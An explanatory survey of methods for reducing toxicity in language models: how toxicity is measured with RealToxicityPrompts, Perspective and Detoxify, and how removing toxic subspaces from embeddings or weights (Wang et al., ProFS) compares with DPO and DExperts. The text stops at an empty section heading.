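# Three ways to make a language model less toxic: removing toxic directions from its representations, filtering its training data, and steering its output

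## What toxicity in a language model is, and how it is measured

In research on language models, toxicity means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. A language model is a program that continues a text by predicting one word after another, which it learns to do from billions of words, most of them from the web. Web text contains insults, slurs and threats, so the model learns to produce those too. Developers have tried to prevent this by deleting toxic documents before training, by removing the internal directions that represent toxicity from the trained model, and by steering the output away from toxic wording as the model writes. Some researchers would rather keep the toxic documents because they think a model that has learned what toxicity looks like is easier to control afterwards. Comparing these proposals requires knowing how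 a model produces text and how researchers measure its toxicity.

### From training text to the next word

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, liken training a language model to a guessing game. The model receives the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the true next word slightly more probable. Researchers call this stage pretraining. Chatbots then learn to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, but much of the research on toxicity uses models that have only been pretrained.

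A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that places the token as a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Tokens with similar meanings are close together in this space. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and from those of the earlier tokens, and adds the result to the list. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) depict this as a stream that runs through the whole model, with every layer contributing to it. The list at a given layer is the model's representation of that token in its context. Because a representation is a point in space, we can ask whether toxic and harmless text differ along particular directions.

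The model uses its last representation to compute a logit, a raw score that may be negative, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", which softmax converts to 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program then samples a word at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Many systems exclude the unlikely words before sampling. Nucleus sampling, for example, keeps only the most probable words that together reach a set probability, such as 0.9, which would exclude "that" here. Each word is still drawn at random, so the same prompt can produce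 a harmless continuation on one run and an abusive one on the next.

A developer can intervene at three points along this route. The first is the corpus, the body of training text. If the developer removes the toxic documents, the model learns its weights from the rest. The second is the middle of the model, where the developer can remove a toxic direction from the representations or change the weights that produce them. The third is the output. If "all" were an insult, the developer could lower its logit from 1.2 to −0.5 without changing any weights. Its probability would fall from 0.44 to about 0.13, and the probabilities of the other three words would rise by the same total. A few methods fit more than one of these categories. Activation steering, for instance, adds a chosen direction to the representations, but only while the model is generating text.

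### RealToxicityPrompts and its two metrics

The definition of toxicity above comes from *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, a page about Perspective API, the free service that Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, runs for publishers and moderators. The service scores a piece of text between 0 and 1. In practice, text counts as toxic if a classifier of this kind gives it a high score, usually 0.5 or more.

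Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used Perspective to build the standard test, *RealToxicityPrompts*. They scored sentences from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale to get enough highly toxic sentences, which are rare on the web. They then split each of the 100,000 sentences in half, used the first half as a prompt, and scored the halves separately. By the 0.5 cut-off, 21,744 of the prompts were toxic and 77,272 were not. The average prompt is about twelve tokens long.

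To test a model, researchers sample 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, and score them for toxicity without the prompt. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. Probability of toxicity is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more.

Suppose a model writes 25 continuations for each of two prompts. For the first prompt, 24 continuations score 0.1 and one scores 0.9. For the second, the highest score is 0.3. The expected maximum toxicity is the average of 0.9 and 0.3, which is 0.6. The probability of toxicity is 0.5, because one of the two prompts led to a toxic continuation, even though only one of the fifty continuations was toxic. Both metrics depend on the worst continuation for each prompt, so they go up as the model writes more continuations. A probability of toxicity of 0.5 therefore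 does not mean that half of what the model writes is abusive.

The test became well known for its result on the harmless prompts. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 on them and a probability of toxicity of 0.48. If every prompt carried the same risk, a model would reach that probability by producing a toxic continuation about 2.6% of the time. If the risk varied between prompts, the average rate would be higher. GPT-3, which is more than a thousand times larger, scored 0.52 and 0.50, so size alone did not reduce toxicity. On toxic prompts, GPT-2 scored 0.75 and 0.88.

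Gehman and colleagues also found 1,225 prompts that drew at least one continuation scoring 0.9 from all five of the unmodified models they tested. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. The innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase such as "full of". Even without a prompt, each model could be expected to produce text scoring above 0.5 at least once in 100 attempts. The toxicity probably comes from the training text, since 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's corpus scored as toxic. These figures are for raw pretrained models from 2018 to 2020 and are a poor guide to present-day chatbots, but most of the detoxification literature uses them as its baseline.

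### Loss and perplexity

A model that wrote only commas would not be toxic, but it would be useless, so studies also measure how well the model still predicts ordinary text. They usually use the loss that training minimises. For a single token, this is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose the model reads "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08. The loss is 0.82 if the next word is "all" and 2.53 if it is "that". Researchers average this loss over a long text that was not part of the training data.

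Perplexity is the same information on another scale. For a text of *n* tokens to which the model gives the probability *P*,

perplexity = *P*^(−1/*n*) = *e*^(average loss).

Suppose a text has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125. Their product is 0.0625, and the perplexity is one over its square root, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both loss and perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so when the loss rises by 0.1, perplexity rises by about 10%, whatever its starting value.

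Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so it suits comparisons between models that share a tokenizer. Detoxification normally leaves a model's tokenizer unchanged, so its perplexity before and after can be compared. Researchers also check fluency by having a separate model measure the perplexity of the text that the first one wrote. A rise in this second figure means that the output has become odd or broken, which is different from the first model getting worse at predicting text. Both figures are averages, so a model can get much worse at predicting one group's way of writing while the overall figure barely changes.

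### Perspective, Detoxify and the trouble with comparing scores

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study Perspective, reports that the service has been available since 2017 and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Perspective was trained on online comments that people had labelled. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the labels do not quite match the published definition of toxicity. Under the definition, a comment must be rude *and* likely to drive people away, but the labellers were told that either was enough. The service also scores each text without information about who is speaking to whom, and it uses only the first 501 characters.

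Perspective's scores can rank texts by toxicity, but they are a poor guide to how much toxicity a corpus or a model's output contains. According to Perspective's documentation, as a user quotes it on GitHub, a score of 0.8 means that eight in ten readers would find the comment toxic. Gehman and colleagues also read the scores as probabilities, and their own judgments matched the scores on 80% of a sample of GPT-2's output. But Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw adjusted the scale on a set of comments of which half were toxic. The toxic share of real corpora is far smaller. By Bayes' rule, a text that has an even chance of being toxic in a half-toxic set has only a 4% chance in a corpus where 4% of the documents are toxic.

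The most common alternative to Perspective is Detoxify, which the content-moderation company Unitary released in 2020. In 2017 users found that Perspective gave the sentence "I am a gay black woman" a toxicity score of 87%, and Jigsaw responded with public competitions to build better classifiers. Unitary's staff write in Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content* that none of the competing teams had released a trained model, so the company trained its own on the competition data. Anyone can download Detoxify and keep a fixed copy, which was never possible with Perspective.

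However, the classifier inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity from its training data, and it reacts strongly to single words. In Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?*, the sentence "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scores 99.70%, but only 0.05% without "stupid". Sentences without rude words can also score high. A plainly worded claim that women are less clever than men gets 91.41%.

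Detoxify and Perspective scores are not interchangeable. The two classifiers were trained on different collections of comments, and there is no reason to expect a score of 0.5 to mean the same level of toxicity on both. The name "Detoxify" also covers three models with different training data. According to the model card for Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, the copies on the model-sharing site Hugging Face give different results from the company's own software library.

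Perspective scores from different dates are not interchangeable, because Jigsaw retrained the model repeatedly without version numbers and often without notice. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the RealToxicityPrompts sentences in February 2023. The number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Some of the changes were clearly corrections. The score for "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Another 232 prompts were newly scored as toxic, and those with the largest increases mostly contained swearwords in unusual compounds or spellings that the older model had missed.

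The drop was not uniform, which makes it harder to correct for. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark then about six months old, and 24 of them changed places in the ranking by share of toxic output. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd. They also rescored the output of UDDIA, a detoxification method then only a few months old. Its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6% for the same text, but its standing relative to older methods got worse.

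Authors often score their own method's output today but copy the figures for rival methods from earlier papers. Because newer versions of Perspective mostly gave lower scores, this gives the new method an unfair advantage. Pozzobon and colleagues advise authors to rescore every text in a comparison and state the date. Readers can apply the same rule by trusting a difference between two methods only if one team scored both outputs with the same version of the same tool.

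That remedy will no longer be available for Perspective after this month. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will end on 31 December 2026 because demand for a standalone product of this kind has fallen, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that benchmarks built on Perspective become irreproducible, since nobody will be able to recover or check a score.

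They also raise an objection that would hold even if the service continued. Developers have used Perspective to filter training corpora, to label the data from which other detoxification tools learn, and then to grade the finished models. If Perspective misjudges a text during filtering or labeling, it will misjudge it again during grading, so the grade cannot reveal the error. Their position paper does not estimate how many published results would change under a better instrument, but the mechanism is hard to dispute, and it is relevant to any study that filters and grades with the same program.

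Hartmann and colleagues recommend that new work use human labels where possible, or open classifiers whose version researchers can report. They also published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, as a fixed reference for historical comparison. The archive covers only existing text, so from January 2027 no one will be able to score a new method's output on the scale that Gehman's team used for GPT-2.

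## Removing a toxic subspace from sentence embeddings

If toxicity lay along only a few directions in a model's representations, a developer could delete those directions and keep everything else. In *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*, Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021) argue that toxicity does lie in such a set of directions, which researchers call a subspace. They worked with BERT, a 2018 Google model that developers use more to classify text than to write it. BERT turns a sentence into an embedding of 768 numbers. After they removed seven directions from these embeddings, a toxicity classifier flagged few of the toxic sentences it had caught before.

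### The precedent of gender bias

The method grew out of work on word2vec, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector, regardless of the sentence it appears in. Subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gives nearly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", so the difference seems to represent gender. Unfortunately, the same arithmetic also produces the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker".

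In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues took the differences between the word vectors in ten pairs such as "she" and "he" and applied principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first direction accounted for much more of the variation than any other. They removed it from the vectors of words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", and left it in those of words like "grandmother" that are gendered by definition. They then used the embeddings to generate 150 analogies to "she" and "he", and asked ten people to rate each one. The share of analogies that at least half of the raters called stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%, while scores on standard tests of word similarity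 hardly changed.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, extended the idea to whole sentences. They collected natural sentences from sources such as Wikipedia, film reviews and Reddit, swapped the gendered words to make pairs ("his fans", "her fans"), and ran PCA on the embeddings. Removing the resulting subspace from BERT lowered its average bias score from 0.354 to 0.256, where zero means no measured bias. The embeddings also became slightly less useful for telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, with accuracy falling from 92.7% to 89.1%. Liang and colleagues warn that their tests can detect bias but cannot prove its absence.

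Wang and colleagues explain that swapping words does not work for toxicity because there are too many offensive words to list, many are offensive only in some contexts, and an insult has no inoffensive counterpart in the way that "he" has "she". Removing toxicity also has a different goal from removing gender bias. An embedding without gender bias should sit midway between male and female, but a sentence midway between toxic and harmless would still be half toxic, so its embedding has to move all the way to the harmless side.

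### Making the pairs and choosing the directions

Wang and colleagues made their pairs by blanking out words. For a sentence of *n* words, their program makes *n* copies and replaces a different word in each with BERT's marker for a missing word. It keeps the copy that a toxicity classifier scores lowest, then blanks out another word in the same way, and continues until the score drops below 0.25. The search is greedy, meaning it takes the best single step each time and never revisits an earlier choice. If the sentence's embedding starts to drift from the original, the program discards the sentence.

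The program blanks out "stupid" and "hateful" in "Another stupid hateful story by a clueless writer" but keeps "clueless". It also makes mistakes, such as blanking out "oh" as well as "stupid" in "you can't be this stupid oh right this is oregon". Classifiers often label any mention of a minority as toxic, because such mentions are common in abuse. To limit this, Wang and colleagues used a classifier whose training data balanced toxic and harmless mentions of minorities.

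BERT then encodes both versions of each sentence. The toxic direction for each pair is *d* = *w*ₜ − *w*ₘ, where *w*ₜ is the embedding of the toxic version and *w*ₘ is the embedding of the masked one. Wang and colleagues pooled these differences with their opposites, −*d*, ran PCA on the combined set and kept 32 components. On Wikipedia comments, the strongest component accounted for more than nine times as much variance as the next. They take this concentration as evidence that a low-dimensional toxic subspace exists.

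Some components are unsafe to remove. Removal sets a sentence's coordinate along the component to zero. If toxic sentences have a coordinate of about 5 and their masked versions about 0, removal makes the toxic sentences resemble the masked ones, but if these values are swapped, it makes the masked sentences resemble toxic ones. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for components where the part removed from *w*ₜ is close to *d* and the part removed from *w*ₘ is far from −*d*.

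They settled on seven components because further ones made little difference. For the Wikipedia comments, they chose all seven using this rule. For their other two corpora, the rule was reliable only for the first two or three, and they found the rest by trial and error on their validation data.

### What the projection takes away

The removal itself is a short formula. For one toxic direction *v* of length 1, the cleaned embedding is

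*ŵ* = *w* − (*w* · *v*)*v*,

where *w* · *v* is the dot product, found by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. For a subspace of seven directions at right angles to one another, the developer subtracts seven such terms.

For example, if an embedding is *w* = (3, 1, 2) and the toxic direction is *v* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), their dot product is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2.6. The toxic part of *w* is therefore 2.6 times *v*, or (1.56, 2.08, 0), and subtracting it from *w* leaves (1.44, −1.08, 2). The dot product of this new vector with *v* is zero, so it has no component along the toxic direction.

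Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine similarity between the original embedding and the cleaned one is 0.72. For a projection of this kind, it equals the length of the cleaned vector divided by the length of the original, or 2.69 over 3.74.

Removal left the third coordinate unchanged because *v* has no component along it, but it changed the other two. Suppose the first coordinate records how informal a sentence is, which is harmless in itself. A purely informal feature is the vector (1, 0, 0), and its dot product with *v* is 0.6. Removal turns it into (0.64, −0.48, 0), which has length 0.8. The feature has lost 20% of its length, or 36% of its squared length, because it overlaps with toxicity.

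Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) state in *Hidden, Not Deleted* that if the cosine between a feature and the deleted direction is ρ, the deletion leaves 1 − ρ² of the feature's squared length. A cosine of 0.8 would leave 36%. In small networks where they had placed two features in exactly opposite directions, deleting one raised the error on the other from 0.020 to 0.046.

A slanted projection can delete *v* and keep the harmless feature intact, but it must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). This factor is 1.25 when the overlap ρ is 0.6, and it grows without limit as the two directions converge. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) uses a slanted projection to protect information that the developer has named in advance, such as a person's profession when removing gender from CVs. The formula that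 Wang and colleagues use does not protect any specific information.

### Results on three corpora

Wang and colleagues tested the method on reader comments from the Civil Comments platform, on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and on RealToxicityPrompts. They used only clear-cut examples, such as Civil Comments posts that more than 75% of annotators had called toxic and posts that none had. For each corpus they trained a linear classifier on BERT's embeddings and set aside 1,000 toxic and 1,000 harmless sentences. The table shows how many of the 1,000 toxic sentences the classifier flagged.

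| Source of the removed directions | Civil Comments | Wikipedia | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 834 | 867 | 890 |
| Civil Comments | 0 | 1 | about 29 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 14 | 37 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 42 | 170 | 98 |

The toxic directions transfer well between corpora. Directions learned from Civil Comments work better on the other two corpora than directions learned from those corpora. Wang and colleagues connect this with the amount of data, since they had 10,682 vectors from Civil Comments for the PCA and 4,992 from RealToxicityPrompts. Removing directions learned from the same corpus as the test sentences also reduced the number of harmless sentences flagged as toxic, from 300 to 0 on Civil Comments, from 134 to 6 on Wikipedia and from 216 to 22 on RealToxicityPrompts. In the transfer tests, the average cosine similarity between original and cleaned embeddings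 was between 0.68 and 0.81. Wang and colleagues conclude that BERT has a toxic subspace, and that removing it takes out toxicity without greatly changing a sentence's meaning.

### Has the toxicity gone?

The classifier was trained on the original embeddings, and Wang and colleagues did not retrain it after the removal. This matters because a linear classifier compares a weighted sum of the coordinates with a fixed threshold. Suppose it adds two coordinates and flags any total above 10. A toxic sentence at (8, 4) scores 12 and a harmless one at (7, 2) scores 9, so it classifies both correctly. If we delete the first coordinate, the totals fall to 4 and 2. The classifier now flags neither sentence and its accuracy falls to 0.5, even though the second coordinate would still separate them with a threshold of 3.

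On a test set that is half toxic, an accuracy of 0.5 can mean either that the toxic information is gone or that every sentence has moved to the same side of the classifier's boundary. After the removal, accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.57 in every test. On Civil Comments, the classifier flagged none of the 2,000 sentences, toxic or harmless. The fall in false alarms is equally consistent with successful detoxification and with every sentence having moved to the harmless side.

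BERT's embeddings are prone to shifts of this kind because they have a large component in common. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, found an average cosine similarity of 0.549 between random pairs of sentences in BERT. The average would be close to 0 if the embeddings were spread evenly around zero. Deleting a direction along which all sentences have similar coordinates moves all their embeddings the same way.

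The differences between toxic and harmless text can contain such a direction. In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) looked for toxic directions in GPT-2 and found that the strongest one in the raw differences was the average embedding of the corpus, which represented common words such as "the" and "and". They filtered it out before going further, but Wang and colleagues skip this step. Wang's formula also lacks the constant that Holstege's team adds after the projection to restore the average.

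The strongest evidence for a shift comes from Wang and colleagues' figures for single components. Before any removal, the classifier flagged 1,001 of the 2,000 Wikipedia sentences. Removing only the first component cut this to 217. Removing only the fifth raised it to 1,978, although the embeddings barely changed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.983 to the originals. Deleting one direction cannot have made nearly a thousand harmless sentences abusive, so it must have pushed almost everything over the classifier's boundary. The drop to 217 could have happened the same way. The selection rule favours components that push sentences towards the harmless side, which partly explains a low count after removal.

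Another of their measurements is hard to reconcile with the claim that removal isolates toxicity. If the projection removed exactly what distinguishes a toxic sentence from its masked version, the cleaned embedding would match the masked one. Wang and colleagues report the distance between these two embeddings relative to the distance before removal, so a perfect match would give 0 and removing nothing would give 1. The values are 1.49 for Civil Comments, 1.71 for Wikipedia and 2.35 for RealToxicityPrompts. The researchers point out that the corpus with the smallest error also gave the best removal. But all three values are above 1, so the cleaned embeddings were further from the masked ones than the toxic originals were.

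Masking a toxic word makes a sentence less toxic, but it also leaves a gap. The gap appears in every pair, so PCA may pick it up. Wang and colleagues could have checked for this by masking harmless words and comparing the directions, but they report no such control.

Choosing the components by trial and error also makes some of the results look better than they should. Wang and colleagues tuned the components for Civil Comments and RealToxicityPrompts on the same sentences they used to measure the falls from 834 to 0 and from 890 to 98. The transfer results are more trustworthy in this respect because they come from other corpora, but they do not rule out a general shift, since a component shared by all BERT embeddings would be present in every corpus.

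A direct test would be to train a new classifier on the cleaned embeddings. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from representations, proves that every linear classifier will fail if and only if the toxic and harmless embeddings have exactly the same average. Wang and colleagues did not check whether the averages match, and their procedure does not guarantee that they do.

### Has the meaning survived?

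Wang and colleagues' evidence that sentences kept their meaning is an average cosine similarity of roughly 0.7 to 0.8. That is not very high compared with Parupudi's 0.549 for unrelated sentences. The comparison is only approximate, because Parupudi averaged BERT's vectors over all the words in a sentence, while Wang and colleagues used the model's built-in summary of the sentence.

Cosine similarity is also a crude measure for BERT. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that between one and five of the 768 coordinates dominate the measure in models of this type. When they deleted a single coordinate from BERT's second-to-last layer, the new similarities between words explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones. The dominant coordinates were not the ones that mattered most to the models' predictions. Cosine similarity can therefore understate or overstate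 how much removing a subspace damages the embeddings.

The cosine here is the share of an embedding's length that remains after the removal, so a value between 0.68 and 0.81 means that the seven directions held very roughly 35% to 54% of its squared length. If the embeddings were spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, seven directions would hold about 1%. Toxicity is unlikely to account for so large a share of an ordinary sentence's embedding. Liang and colleagues measured the damage from removing gender by testing the cleaned embeddings on other tasks, such as judging film reviews. Wang and colleagues ran no such tests, so the damage from their method is unknown.

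### From embeddings to generated text

Wang and colleagues deliberately left out text generation because turning a cleaned embedding back into words requires another component, and they could not have told whether the subspace or that component caused any improvement. This is a reasonable way to study geometry, but their method therefore can't be compared with others on expected maximum toxicity or probability of toxicity, and their suggestion that the subspace could prevent toxic output was a conjecture.

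Later work on models that write text gives the conjecture mixed support. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, also find a small toxic subspace in models as recent as Qwen3. *From Directions to Cones* (2025), however, reports failing to find a toxic direction using a collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. Removing one candidate direction made the model's output unintelligible, and removing another stopped outright refusals but still did not make the model write toxic text. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) suggests that a direction found by comparing the average representations of toxic and harmless text may predict toxicity without causing the model to produce it, which could explain such failures.

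## Removing a toxic subspace from a model's weights

Two later methods apply Wang and colleagues' idea to models that write text. Uppaal and colleagues presented ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces) at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Duan and colleagues built on it with GLOSS (Global Toxic Subspace Suppression), which they published at the language-technology conference ACL in 2026.

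Both methods change a model's weights once, using a formula. The developer needs a few hundred pairs of toxic and harmless passages but no further training, and the edited model runs as fast as the original. The edit also covers prompts that nobody anticipated, because the edited layer can no longer add anything along the deleted directions. An output filter, by contrast, has to detect each toxic sentence as the model produces it.

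### What ProFS changes

Each layer of a language model has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's representation separately. The feed-forward network first turns the representation into several thousand numbers called activations. It then uses them as weights in a sum:

output = *m*₁*v*₁ + *m*₂*v*₂ + … + *m*ₙ*v*ₙ.

The activations *m* depend on the text, but the value vectors *v* are the fixed columns of a weight matrix, *W*. ProFS edits *W* because earlier research found that many value vectors correspond to recognisable concepts.

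The new matrix is

*W*′ = (*I* − *P*)*W*.

Here *P* is the matrix that projects a vector onto the toxic subspace, and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Multiplying by *I* − *P* therefore subtracts the toxic part of every value vector and keeps the rest. Wang and colleagues did the same to finished embeddings. ProFS does it in advance to the vectors that the feed-forward network combines to form its output, so no combination of activations can give that output a toxic component, although attention and the unedited layers can still add one.

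### Finding the toxic directions

Uppaal and colleagues used an existing collection of paired passages. The two passages in a pair usually share an opening, but one continues harmlessly and the other comes from a model steered towards toxicity. ProFS runs both passages through the model being edited and records their embeddings at each layer it will change. It then finds each layer's toxic subspace in three steps.

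1. Subtract the harmless embedding from the toxic one. For pair *i*, this gives the difference *t*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ⁺ − *x*ᵢ⁻.
2. Compute the average harmless embedding, *μ*, which mostly encodes common words, and remove from each difference its component along *μ*.
3. Stack the differences as the rows of a matrix and apply singular value decomposition (SVD). Like PCA, this yields directions *v* in order of importance, here measured by the sum of (*t*ᵢ · *v*)² over all pairs. The first *k* directions form the toxic subspace.

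To see what a direction represents, researchers take its dot product with each token's output vector, which the model uses to compute that token's logit. The direction promotes the highest-scoring tokens. In layer 14 of GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the first direction promotes obscenities, and the second promotes "damn", "really", "kinda" and "stupid". The third and fourth promote words such as "disclaimer" and "globalization", which look like topics. The team therefore removed two directions from each of layers 15 to 24 of GPT-2 medium. They removed ten in larger models.

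### Why subtraction should isolate toxicity

The justification for these steps is a factor model, which treats each embedding as a sum of a few hidden ingredients:

*x*⁺ = *a*⁺*μ* + *Bf* + *Cg* + *u*⁺

*x*⁻ = *a*⁻*μ* + *Cg* + *u*⁻

The columns of *B* are the toxic directions, and *f* records how strongly the passage uses each one. *Cg* is the context that both passages share, *u* is noise, and *a* is the amount of the common average in each passage. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the context, and removing the component along *μ* then cancels the average. This leaves the toxic part, minus any overlap with *μ*, plus some noise.

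SVD then separates the toxic part from the noise, because toxicity pushes many differences in the same few directions while noise scatters them. In the simplest case, with one toxic direction and purely random noise, the error bound is proportional to 1/√*N* + 1/√*D*, where *N* is the number of pairs and *D* the number of dimensions. GPT-2 medium has 1,024 dimensions, so going from 50 pairs to 500 cuts this sum from 0.17 to 0.08, but doubling to 1,000 pairs only cuts it to 0.06. The measured toxicity levels off in a similar way as pairs are added.

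The method assumes that the two passages in each pair share their context, and this assumption is weak. In one published example, the harmless passage concerns a television advertisement featuring Donald Trump Jr., while the toxic one concerns an advertisement featuring Snoop Dogg. In another, about netball associations, neither passage is toxic. The context therefore cancels only in part, which probably explains why topics appear in the third and fourth directions. Removing ten directions from the larger models may also delete some topics, since the team's statistical estimate of the number of directions was usually two or three.

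### Why swapped labels make no difference

People often disagree about what is toxic, so some pairs in a training set may have their labels swapped. This has almost no effect on ProFS. Swapping a pair's labels turns *t*ᵢ into −*t*ᵢ, but SVD uses only (*t*ᵢ · *v*)², which is the same for both.

Suppose there are two differences, (2, 1) and (1, 2). Both point roughly along the diagonal (1, 1), so SVD picks that direction. If someone mislabels the second pair, its difference becomes (−1, −2), which still lies close to the same diagonal line, so SVD picks the same direction. With a method that averages the differences, the mislabelled pair changes the result from (1.5, 1.5) to (0.5, −0.5), which is at right angles to the correct direction.

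The usual alternative to editing is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Uppaal and colleagues show, for a simplified model, that the first DPO step is an average of this kind that mixes the toxic directions with *μ* and noise. In GPT-2 medium, that step also overlapped with the ProFS subspace far more than a random matrix did. They therefore describe ProFS as a denoised version of a single DPO step, though their argument does not cover later steps.

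The experiment's results matched the prediction about labels. With half the labels swapped, GPT-2 medium's toxicity after ProFS was 28.2, compared with 26.8 when all the labels were correct. After DPO with half the labels swapped, it was 51.4, higher than the original model's 48.0. The ProFS result changed slightly, partly because *μ* comes from the passages labelled harmless, and swapping labels changes which passages those are.

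The drawback of this robustness is that ProFS finds whatever most distinguishes the two sets of passages, whether or not that is toxicity. For example, one direction it deletes includes "really" and "kinda", which are informal but not toxic. The proof also covers only swapped labels, not pairs in which neither passage is toxic.

### Results for ProFS

The toxicity figures here are average Detoxify scores, multiplied by 100, for continuations of the most provocative prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. They are not comparable with expected maximum toxicity. Perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text. Uppaal and colleagues used 500 pairs for ProFS and 2,000 for DPO.

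| Model | Toxicity, original | After DPO | After ProFS | Perplexity, original | After ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 48.0 | 36.4 | 26.8 | 29.7 | 32.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.5 | 36.4 | 30.4 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 33.5 | 24.0 | 26.0 | 8.2 | 8.8 |
| OPT 6.7B | 46.5 | 45.3 | 43.5 | 14.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-J 6B | 45.3 | 43.7 | 37.4 | 13.2 | 14.5 |

ProFS beat DPO on four of the five models. It removed 44% of the measured toxicity from GPT-2 medium but only 6% from OPT. It usually did modest damage to the models. GPT-2 medium's perplexity rose by 9%, and Mistral's average score on seven tests of reasoning and knowledge fell from 64.2 to 63.6. The largest drop on a single test was three points, on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

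DPO looks stronger when it has more data. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 medium on all 24,576 pairs in the same collection, and its toxicity fell 61%, from 0.545 to 0.210 on the scale from 0 to 1. The comparison is rough because the two teams generated and scored their texts separately, but it suggests that ProFS reduces toxicity more than DPO when pairs are scarce and perhaps less when they are plentiful.

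In the ProFS team's own comparison, DExperts reduced GPT-2 medium's toxicity to 13.9, about half the level that ProFS reached. DExperts adjusts each word's probability with the help of two additional models. It was slower than ProFS and its text was less natural, with a perplexity of 26.4 under a larger GPT-2 model, compared with 19.0 for ProFS and 18.5 for the original model. On these figures, DExperts is the better choice for a developer who wants the least toxicity and can accept slower, less fluent output.

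The team concludes from the same comparison that only ProFS withstands noisy labels, but they tested DExperts differently. For ProFS and DPO, they swapped half the labels. For DExperts, they swapped the model trained on toxic text with the one trained on harmless text, which makes the method generate toxic text, and its toxicity score rose to 88. ProFS is robust to swapped labels, but this test is little evidence of how DExperts would perform with a few mistakes in its training data.

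### Deleting the wrong directions

A projection removes whatever lies along the chosen directions, so they must be chosen well. When Uppaal and colleagues skipped the removal of *μ*, GPT-2 medium's toxicity fell to 9.9, which would have been the best result in the study. But perplexity rose from 29.7 to 94.9, because the edit had deleted the direction that carries the most common words. The output scored as less toxic largely because it was no longer coherent English. The model continued "The quick brown fox" with "urchin" and an invented Latin name, and "Bloody Sunday" with stray punctuation and fragments of code.

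The choice of layers matters just as much. Editing layers 15 to 24 gave the main result, a toxicity score of 26.8. Editing layers 1 to 10 raised toxicity by more than half, to 74.6, and editing all 24 layers left it at 49.8 while perplexity rose to 46.3. The usual explanation is that early layers handle surface features of the text and later ones handle meaning. This may explain why editing the early layers did not reduce toxicity, but it does not explain why toxicity increased.

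### Rebuilding toxicity from harmless vectors

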